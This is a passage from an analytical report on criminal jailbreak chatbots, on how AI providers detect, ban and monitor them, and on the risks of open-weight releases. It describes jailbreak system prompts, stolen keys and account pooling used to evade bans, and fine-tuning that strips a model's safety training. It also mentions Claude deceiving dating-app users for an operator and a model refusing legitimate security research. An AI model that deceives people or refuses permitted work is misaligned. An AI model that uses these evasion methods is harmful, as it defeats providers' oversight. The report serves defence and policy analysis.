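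The other view is that malicious chatbots mainly serve beginners. Rapid7 describes a split between cheap tools that help inexperienced criminals write scams in bulk and specialised platforms for more precise attacks. It finds little evidence that the free tool KawaiiGPT does anything technically advanced, but thinks such tools make crime seem easy and low-risk to newcomers.

Beginners' crimes would rarely appear in threat reports, because a phishing email doesn't normally reveal which chatbot wrote it. Suppose 1,000 beginners each use malicious chatbots to commit five small frauds a year. If the police investigate one fraud in 100 and examine the offender's computer in one of every ten investigations, they would find evidence of a chatbot in about five of the 5,000 cases. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that beginners don't use these services.

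But criminals who use these services may not depend on them. The person who built the denial-of-service tool was also a beginner, and needed only an ordinary coding assistant. Stolen ChatGPT accounts start at ten cents, according to Muncaster, and many uncensored models are free. A beginner who lost access to a malicious chatbot might need a few hours to find a replacement, or might give up, and nobody has measured how often each happens.

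Service closures could help show whether criminals depend on these services. When WormGPT closed in 2023, or when three services lost their OpenAI models in January 2024, researchers could have followed known customers' forum accounts to see whether they switched tools, stopped posting or carried on as before. The services had so few paying customers that any effect on overall crime would probably have been too small to notice.

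The sellers depend on commercial AI platforms more than their customers depend on the sellers. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe the underground market as relying on these platforms, while a customer can often go to the same AI companies directly or download a model for free.

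## What can AI providers see and stop?

When a malicious chatbot runs on a commercial model, the model's provider receives every request in full. The provider can refuse or block a request, or close the account that sent it. But it first has to distinguish the service from its ordinary customers, and a seller who loses one account can often get another.

### What reaches the provider

A provider can look for a malicious chatbot in four kinds of information, though each possible sign also has an innocent explanation:

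| What the provider receives | What could give a seller away | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Constant requests for phishing emails or malware | A security company is testing its clients' defences |
| System prompt | The same jailbreak and criminal brand name before every request | A researcher is studying jailbreaks |
| Account and payment details | Many new accounts that share a card or an internet address | A company has opened separate accounts for its teams |
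| Traffic patterns | One account busy day and night, on unrelated subjects | A popular app has many users |

The system prompt is probably the most useful of these. The seller sends it with every request, and few ordinary customers would tell a model that its name is Kriminal and it has no rules. A provider that finds the prompt in one account can search for the same wording in others.

But some harmful services have system prompts that look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, while telling users that everyone they met was real. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks of April 2026. The prompt looked like one for a normal companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude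 stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

The provider also can't see the seller's forum adverts, the customers' names or how anyone uses the answers. Outsiders sometimes supply the missing information. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company.

Investigators can search only the records the provider has kept. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their requests, and Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers have avoided its controls.

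### Refusals and filters

Refusal training works on each request as it arrives, so the provider doesn't need to know who is asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that UNC795, a China-based hacking group, used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused to build the prohibited tools the group asked for, but the group kept coming back for help with research and faulty code, so it presumably found those answers useful.

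Jailbreaks can overcome refusal training, so providers also filter requests and answers with classifiers, which they can update without retraining the model. The main difficulty is that criminal requests are rare, so even a small error rate can lead a classifier to flag more legitimate requests than criminal ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10 million requests a day and that one in 10,000 is criminal. Its classifier catches 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

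criminal requests flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless requests flagged = 9,999,000 × 0.005 ≈ 49,995

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are criminal. If the provider blocked them all, it would turn away about 53 harmless requests for every criminal one.

Counting flags across a whole account helps a lot. With the same error rates, an ordinary customer who sends 200 requests would trigger about one flag, while a malicious chatbot that sends 200 requests, half of them criminal, would trigger about 95. The provider can therefore investigate accounts with many flags instead of reacting to each flag. This works less well for security companies, because their staff write about malware all day and the classifier would keep flagging their legitimate requests.

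Classifiers also struggle when a harmful project consists of harmless-looking parts. Google Threat Intelligence Group studied HONESTCUE, a malicious program that, while running, sends Gemini requests for pieces of ordinary code. Google's analysts thought the requests alone were unlikely to look malicious. The harm came from the rest of the program, which Gemini never received.

Anthropic similarly concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in technical fields such as biology, after its own classifier let through work on toxins that could have led to medicines or weapons. The same is true of much security work, since a penetration tester and a criminal hacker may need the same code.

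A determined attacker can also keep trying different techniques until one works. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. A seller testing jailbreaks could do the same. But thousands of failed attempts are easy to notice, and the provider can use them to improve its classifier.

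### Closing accounts and retiring models

Google's action against Xanthorox is the clearest case of a provider deliberately cutting off a malicious chatbot. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the company disabled all the accounts it had identified, along with the seller's projects in AI Studio, Google's website for building software on Gemini. The group doesn't say how many accounts it found or how long they had been running.

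The seller certainly lost some access through the ban, but there is little evidence that this ended the service, which had other suppliers and kept its storefront. Nobody has published tests of the chatbot from before and after the ban that would show whether it stopped working, got worse or changed models.

Retiring the two Davinci models had a more obvious effect, because it stopped Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT, but OpenAI did so to remove old models, not to stop criminals.

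Unlike banning a seller, retiring a model cuts off every account's access to it at once, including stolen accounts and accounts the provider has never noticed, so the seller can't regain access by opening a new one.

The three services were also unusually easy to stop. A seller who switched to a newer OpenAI model would have had to add a jailbreak. The sellers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT sold program code for a one-time payment, so they had little reason to send buyers a repaired version.

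The case supports retiring old models with weak guardrails promptly once better ones are available. But a provider could hardly retire a popular model just to stop a few small sellers, because every lawful customer would have to change their software too.

Bans are more precise, but they work only until the seller switches to another account. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hackers were using software to register accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several AI companies. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Sellers of criminal chatbots have far less money than Alibaba, but they can buy accounts from the same kinds of supplier.

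How much a ban disrupts a seller's business depends on how quickly it comes and how much a new account costs. For example, a seller might take in $5,000 a month from customers and pay $40 for each replacement account. If the provider bans an account every week, the seller spends roughly $160 a month on replacements, a small share of revenue. If the provider bans each account after an hour, the seller needs 720 accounts a month, which cost $28,800, and the business fails. But if accounts cost ten cents, the lowest price Muncaster reports for stolen ChatGPT logins, even hourly bans cost the seller only $72 a month. Logins at that price may not include API access, so a real seller would probably pay more.

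Providers therefore look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends looking for the network addresses that account-pooling services use.

Some services survive because nobody removes them. Lin and colleagues found 198 free malicious projects on Poe and FlowGPT, and most stayed up after the researchers disclosed them. The two websites could have deleted the projects individually. That would have been harder for OpenAI, whose models ran most of the projects, because the requests probably arrived through the websites' own accounts, mixed with other users' requests.

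### Stolen keys and shared accounts

An API key works like a password. Whoever holds it can send requests, and the provider charges the key's owner. Companies sometimes leave keys in public code or in apps that anyone can download, and criminals search for them.

Storm-2139 is the best-documented network built on such keys. It is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote software to get around the guardrails, others adapted it and sold access at different prices, and customers used it mainly to make sexual images of celebrities. The group did not sell a criminal chatbot like WormGPT, but a seller of one could get a model in the same way.

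In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and released the legal papers in January 2025. Members then speculated about who the defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. In February, Microsoft named four people, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

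Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the group, and the quarrelling supports this. But the company doesn't report whether the customers found another supplier. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single access point had more than 3,500 users. That gives some idea of the possible demand, although the sender was accusing a rival and may have exaggerated.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) shows why one company would have trouble stopping such a network alone. It alleges that two of the four named defendants ran access points that also used several other companies' AI services, and that a third had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Those sellers could still offer access to other companies' services if Microsoft cancelled every stolen Azure key. The complaint also accuses four of seven unnamed customers of making abusive images, while the other three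 had apparently used the stolen access without breaking Microsoft's content rules. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit.

Stolen keys also hide criminals, because their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The hacker switched between keys, so the requests mixed with those of the real owners. In another case, Anthropic found that criminals had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider may still notice that a small shop's account has begun sending requests about hacking, but banning the account would punish the shop. The provider has to cancel the key instead and help the owner find the leak.

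Criminals steal login sessions as well as keys. Okta examined data from 5,871 infected computers after it was released on Telegram in August 2026. About 7% of the computers held Anthropic login tokens, which keep a browser signed in without re-entering the password. Of the 561 tokens, 164 had not expired, though some of those may already have been useless because a provider can cancel a token early.

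Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026) found that the average underground price of AI accounts had more than doubled during the year, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Google links the rise to growing demand, but better enforcement could also have raised prices by making accounts scarcer. If the number of accounts sold fell while prices rose, enforcement would be the more likely cause.

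Resellers create a related problem even when nobody has stolen anything, because they mix many people's requests together. Poison Claude, the cut-price reseller, sends each customer's request through one of a pool of accounts. Okta found a page its operators had left exposed, which listed 881 users, 872 of them active. One person's requests may be spread over several accounts, and each account may carry requests from dozens of people. In any one account, the provider then sees only some of a criminal's requests, mixed with other people's coding questions, and can't block the criminal without blocking everyone who shares the account.

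Buyers take risks with these resellers too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

### Identity checks and restricted models

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, would check. Anthropic says it can also require a check when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and that it bans accounts that fail.

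Identity checks do little about stolen keys, because the real owner may already have passed them. They may not stop false accounts either. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated had automated getting past identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The checks can still be worthwhile if they raise the price of an account from ten cents to $40.

Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device. Passkeys would make it harder to create thousands of accounts automatically, although a person could still open one by hand. Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that soon expire. It sells systems that do both, but the reasoning holds regardless, since a stolen key is much less useful to a thief if it expires within an hour instead of working until somebody notices.

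A provider can also keep its most capable hacking models away from the general public. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected users and puts stronger cyber safeguards on Fable, its best generally available model. The hacking operations Anthropic investigated from December 2025 to August 2026 all used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That is encouraging, but Fable was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

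Fable's safeguards also seem to have moved some misuse to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. The sellers of malicious chatbots could do the same, and most would lose little, because a chatbot that writes phishing emails doesn't need the best hacking model.

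Restricting access also gives criminals something new to steal or resell. ReliaQuest saw accounts for approved security professionals being offered. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Does any company see the whole service?

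ThreatDown argues that services like Kriminal are hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. Cloudflare can see the site's traffic but not its purpose, and NowPayments can see a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought. Closing the service therefore requires about a dozen complaints to different companies, each of which can remove only part of it.

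The suppliers differ a great deal in what they can see, though, and in how much damage they could do by withdrawing:

| Kriminal's supplier | What it can see | What Kriminal would lose |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Requests, answers and the system prompt | Its main model |
| OpenRouter | The same, for the specialised agents | Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 |
| Tavily | Search queries | Live web search |
| Google Cloud | Activity on the web server | Its current hosting |
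| Cloudflare | Visitors' traffic | Traffic handling and some protection |
| NowPayments | Payments | Its current checkout |

xAI doesn't need to see the whole service before it acts. Kriminal's jailbreak, which includes the service's name, arrives with every request. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out that Grok's rules, updated on 14 August, ban both jailbreaking and reselling its answers. xAI could close the account for either reason without knowing who hosts the website or how customers pay.

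The model provider is also the hardest supplier to replace. A seller can switch web hosts or cryptocurrency checkouts without changing the product, but a new model may refuse more requests, write worse code or need a different jailbreak. The shutdown of the three Davinci services shows how much a seller can depend on one model.

But a provider can cut off access only to its own model. Kriminal's operators already have an OpenRouter account, so if xAI cut them off, they might be able to move their customers to Mistral Large or Llama 3.3 within a day. As far as anyone has reported, the Davinci services had no second supplier. ThreatDown is therefore right that no single company can reliably shut down a service with several suppliers, though it understates how much the AI companies can see.

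Sometimes it isn't clear who the model provider is. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms. Poison Claude advertises that it relies on free credit from Amazon accounts, and an example answer on the website of Ecomagent, another reseller, carried a label suggesting that it came through Google's platform. In such cases Anthropic made the model, but Amazon or Google would hold the account and payment records. Okta reported its findings to all three companies.

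Companies that know about a problem may still disagree about what to do. When Okta told Cloudflare about Poison Claude, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site, but as of 16 July 2026 it had declined to act on another of the reseller's web addresses. SiliconANGLE found no public statement about whether anyone had closed the accounts behind Kriminal, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI failed to act or acted quietly.

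By sharing findings, suppliers can piece together activity that each sees only in part. The studio behind the dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic passed details to those companies and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. For a service like Kriminal, the system prompt and billing details would be the most useful to share, because they could reveal the same seller at another AI company. But one company's mistake could get an innocent customer banned by all of them, so each company should check its own records before acting on a tip.

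### Who pays for the monitoring?

To find malicious chatbots, a provider has to store and sometimes read what its customers write, and those customers may be passing on other people's messages. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had sent Claude almost 300,000 requests over ten days from its own customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Tracing this traffic exposed a serious breach of those customers' privacy, but it also let Anthropic's investigators see companies' internal code and working passwords.

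Using an unofficial reseller such as Poison Claude offers little protection from the provider's monitoring, and it probably adds a second reader with fewer rules. Okta notes that such a reseller can also read every request and may sell what it collects.

Identity checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable document, and others, such as a journalist's source, have good reasons not to give their name. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, some software for pooling AI access is popular with people whose governments censor the internet. Measures against resale will catch some of these users along with the criminals. Location is an especially crude sign of abuse. Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones. Many resellers' customers live there, but so do billions of other people. Okta reports that Anthropic has said it will remove the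 system because it now has other methods.

Security researchers lose out when a model refuses legitimate work, as GPT-5.3-codex did in Forescout's tests. Providers can't simply trust anyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals and spies make the same claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, told Gemini it was a security researcher while planning attacks on American targets. Programmes for approved professionals are a better solution, but they favour people whose employers can vouch for them. Independent researchers, and those in countries the provider doesn't serve, may have weaker tools than criminals who buy stolen accounts.

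Automatic bans pose the greatest risk to lawful resellers. Like a criminal seller, an honest company that builds a chatbot on Claude adds a system prompt, forwards strangers' requests and charges a markup. If one of its customers asks for malware, a ban on the company's account could put it out of business. Providers could reduce that risk by asking resellers to attach an anonymous customer number to each request, which would make it possible to block one customer without banning the whole account. A criminal seller could invent the numbers, but would have to keep them believable.

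Some of these measures affect far more innocent people than others. Searching for a known criminal system prompt affects few, as does cancelling a stolen key, which also helps the key's owner. Demanding identity documents affects every customer. The evidence so far gives providers good reason to use the narrow measures and to check accounts that already look suspicious. The case for checking everyone is much weaker, because a seller with a stolen key would still get through.

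## What do the findings mean for releasing open weights?

The evidence about malicious chatbots gives developers little reason to withhold open-weight models that are no better than those already available. A criminal who wants phishing emails or simple malware can get a suitable model for free or rent a jailbroken commercial one. The evidence is much less reassuring about models that can break into computer networks by themselves, because it comes mostly from sellers who had access to commercial models that were better than the open-weight ones.

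### Marginal risk

Criminals could misuse almost any capable model, so the possibility of misuse doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a new model's weights. It is more useful to ask how much harm the release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or older technology such as web search:

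marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

They propose six steps for assessing it. Here is how the steps might apply to two kinds of crime:

| Step | Phishing emails | Attacks on company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Fraudsters write emails in bulk | Criminals direct an AI agent to break in |
| Existing risk | High, since people and older models already write them | Growing, since criminals already use commercial and uncensored models |
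| Existing defences | Spam filters and checks on senders | Software updates, intrusion detection and AI providers' monitoring |
| Evidence that the release adds risk | Weak, since free models already write readable emails | Depends on how far the model surpasses existing downloads |
| Ease of new defences | Fairly easy, since many filters work whoever wrote the email | Harder, since somebody must repair flaws before attackers use them |
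| Main uncertainty | Whether better writing brings in more victims | Whether defenders will keep having better tools than attackers |

The same release can therefore add almost nothing to one crime and a lot to another.

As with uplift, the answer depends on what an open-weight model is compared with. Almost every new model looks dangerous next to a search engine, so that baseline is too weak. Using the best commercial model with its safeguards switched off sets the baseline too high, because criminals who jailbreak that model still face refusals, bans and extra costs.

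Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six gave incomplete assessments. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people. They had seen tools for finding software flaws advertised on the dark web, but couldn't tell whether the tools used open models. The later work on Xanthorox and Kriminal helps to answer that question, at least for chatbots.

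*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, used the same approach. It recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open models then available. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, but it has little bearing on those of 2026, which are far better at hacking.

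Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenAI, warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release clearly increases the risk. If each of ten models is 5% more capable than the last, every release looks minor, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one before the series began. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering total risk as well as marginal risk.

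### The case for release

Open-weight models are not the main source of the malicious chatbots that investigators have identified, which is one argument for releasing weights. Six of the seven services with a known backend in 2023 used OpenAI's models, and the best-documented recent services rely heavily on commercial models. A ban on new open-weight models would not have stopped most of these sellers. But the 2023 sample is small and old, and Kriminal also uses two open-weight models through a hosting company.

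Keeping weights private doesn't reliably stop criminals from misusing a model. Sellers can jailbreak a commercial model, and some providers also let customers fine-tune one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API, undermined its safety training. The attack also worked on the open-weight Llama 2. The paper argues that restricting downloads doesn't fix this weakness.

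That is true, but OpenAI can afterwards inspect the training examples, delete the altered model and check the next customer's examples more carefully. Meta cannot delete a copy of Llama 2 that someone has altered on their own computer.

Supporters of open release also point to its benefits for people defending against crime. A bank's security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse a suspicious program, without sending confidential data to an AI company. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't change or retire such a model once people are using it, and that some safety research requires the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's guardrails can prevent legitimate research, for example on toxic language. These benefits are real, but nobody has measured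 them in a way that allows direct comparison with the harm from malicious chatbots.

The last part of the case is that people have already downloaded thousands of uncensored models. Withholding another model of the same quality would therefore deprive criminals of very little, while lawful users would lose a new option. This argument works well for ordinary models, but not for a model much better than anything people can download, because criminals don't already have an equivalent.

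### The case for caution

Sellers have chosen commercial models largely because those models gave better answers. That reason weakens as open-weight models improve. Most identified services rent commercial models, but this may be a poor guide to what sellers would do after the release of a much better open-weight model.

But quality can't be the only reason. Kriminal's code still listed Grok 3 as its main model in August 2026, two months after Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was almost certainly more capable. Hardware costs and a jailbreak that already works may also discourage sellers from switching, so they might move to a better open-weight model more slowly than the argument suggests.

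Losing monitoring is a more certain problem. When a criminal runs a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider can block the requests or learn from them. Much of what we know about how criminals use AI comes from Google's and Anthropic's records, so a shift to private models would also make that use harder to study.

Some monitoring is still possible after the weights are published, because some users will rent access from a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models their customers are using and could work with developers to monitor misuse. A company that only rents out computers normally knows less. Monitoring by hosts would have caught a seller like Kriminal's, who bought access to Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, but not a gang running the model on its own machines.

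A developer also can't recall weights after publishing them, even if testers find a serious danger a month later. If it waits six months, it can still publish them. This makes waiting more valuable when a model has new abilities that nobody has tested thoroughly. But waiting also hurts defenders, and it achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

Open-weight models could also help sellers who rent commercial ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because they can study it without being monitored. A seller might develop a jailbreak on a downloaded model and then use it on Grok. An investigator would identify Grok as the backend but miss the open-weight model's role.

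### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months in most of its 2025 tests. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion using different tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

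AISI also has a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The British and American institutes used it to test Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
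| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American closed models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that the model was catching up but the best closed models were more reliable in long operations.

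The latest estimate of the gap is slightly larger than AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates are based on different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown.

A gap in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, because a model six months behind can be much weaker when closed models are improving quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reported that these two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed attempt. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and no way in was deliberately built into it. Closed models have therefore moved ahead again, but if the gap stays at about six months, criminals could be downloading models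 with similar abilities by the middle of 2027.

These comparisons probably overstate the advantage that closed models give criminals. AISI and CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while a criminal would have to get past them. GLM-5.2 has weaker protection. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals in its hacking tests. The results may differ because some requests were more openly malicious than others. In any case, someone running the model privately could remove the refusals.

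Open-weight models can be cheaper too. AISI estimates that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a criminal could afford many more attempts with it.

### Criminals who never buy a chatbot

Studies of malicious chatbots can't show how much crime involves open-weight models, because they leave out people who run a free model themselves. These people don't need a seller, so researchers won't find them by buying chatbots. They also place no adverts, leave no billing links in a website's code and have no customers who might complain.

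Two invented groups of 1,000 criminals show how misleading this can be. In each group, 100 people buy access to a malicious chatbot and 900 use a model directly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose chatbot uses an open-weight model | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Direct users who choose an open-weight model | 500 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Share of all criminals using open-weight models | 51% | 6% |

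A study of chatbot sellers would find that open-weight models served 10% of buyers in both groups. That figure would be correct for the services, but as an estimate of overall misuse it would be far off in Group A and slightly off in Group B. We don't know which group is closer to reality.

The leaked chats of The Gentlemen ransomware group are some evidence of private use that no study of chatbot sellers would have found. But we can't estimate how common private use is from one group, or from download figures for uncensored models, which include too many lawful users.

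Police and companies that investigate break-ins could provide a better estimate by recording every AI model they find on offenders' computers. Their sample would leave out criminals who don't get caught and might overrepresent careless ones, but it would include people who never bought from a seller.

### If monitoring pushes criminals to private models

Open-weight models also affect how much providers can achieve by monitoring their own models. Some of the criminals whom a provider blocks will give up, while others will move to a model on their own machine. Three quantities determine the overall effect:

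- m is the share of misuse that monitoring blocks
- s is the share of blocked misuse that moves to private models
- r is how useful those models are to a criminal, compared with the commercial model

The misuse that moves and still succeeds cancels part of the benefit:

net reduction = m − m × s × r = m(1 − sr)

As an illustration with invented values, suppose criminals use a commercial model for 1,000 frauds. Monitoring blocks 60% of them, so m is 0.6 and 600 frauds stop. Half of the blocked frauds move to private models, so s is 0.5 and 300 continue there. Those models are 70% as useful, so r is 0.7 and the 300 attempts do as much harm as 210 of the original frauds. The net reduction is 600 − 210 = 390 frauds, or 0.39 of the total:

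0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.39

As private models improve, r approaches 1 and monitoring achieves less. The effect is stronger when more criminals are willing to move:

| Usefulness of private models (r) | Net reduction if half move (s = 0.5) | Net reduction if 90% move (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

If half of the blocked misuse moves to private models, monitoring still prevents 30% of the harm even when those models are just as good, because the other half stops. But the share that moves (s) and the relative quality of private models (r) probably rise together, since a better model gives more people a reason to move. If r rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and s from 0.5 to 0.9, the net reduction in harm would fall from 39% to 11%.

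The calculation can also estimate one part of a new model's marginal risk. Suppose a release raises r from 0.7 to 0.8, while m stays at 0.6 and s at 0.5. The extra harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, equivalent to 30 frauds in every 1,000. This leaves out criminals who were already using private models, who would also benefit from the better model even though monitoring never affected them. It also leaves out blocked criminals who open an account with another provider.

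Nobody has measured m, s or r for real criminals. For phishing, r may already be close to 1, since small models can write passable emails. For hacking difficult targets, it could be much lower. But r could also exceed 1, because a private model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one that often refuses. The best evidence would come from tracking what blocked users do next, but a provider can't easily do that once they leave.

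### Testing a deliberately misused version

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to do to it what a criminal would. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but too few resources to build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by training it further, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities stayed about the same. This is the most important result for malicious chatbots because it shows that the published model's guardrails would not stop a capable seller.

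They then tried to make the model better at hacking by training it on 264 practice challenges, with security tools and web search. They blocked websites that contained the answers. The training barely helped. The altered model scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on every hacking test, and in simulated networks it failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

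The researchers did similar training for biology, where removing refusals and adding web search made a larger difference. The altered model still scored below o3 on most tests, and another open-weight model usually came close to what gpt-oss could do before the training. OpenAI published the weights after its safety group judged the altered versions to be below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields, as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports.

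This is a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and that they didn't train the competing models in the same way. The threshold also concerns severe harm, not ordinary fraud, so a model can fall well below it and still write thousands of phishing emails.

Few developers seem to follow this example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI's tests partly filled that gap, but it ran them after the release and didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

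### Safeguards that stay with the model

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model became more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models that received only safety training at the end.

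OpenAI had less success. It filtered out harmful material and roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training sets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because removing a narrow subject almost completely may work better than reducing text on a broad one.

Filtering training data seems much less promising against the sellers of malicious chatbots. A phishing email is mostly ordinary persuasive writing, and malware uses the same programming skills as lawful software. A developer could remove examples of both, but a model that writes good business emails would probably still write good fraudulent ones.

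Another approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to prevent fine-tuning after release from restoring abilities or behaviour that the developer removed. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, outside testers have found that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems* notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That might deter a curious beginner, but not a seller who expects to earn the money back from one customer. Tamper resistance also offers no protection once one skilled person has altered the model and uploaded the result.

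*Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in such safeguards but acknowledges that they are at an early stage. For now, a developer should assume that a determined person can remove any protection it adds.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through an API and publishes the weights later. During the API stage, the developer can see how people misuse the model, fix problems and give outsiders time to test it. Software companies can also use the model to find and repair flaws in their products before criminals have an unrestricted copy.

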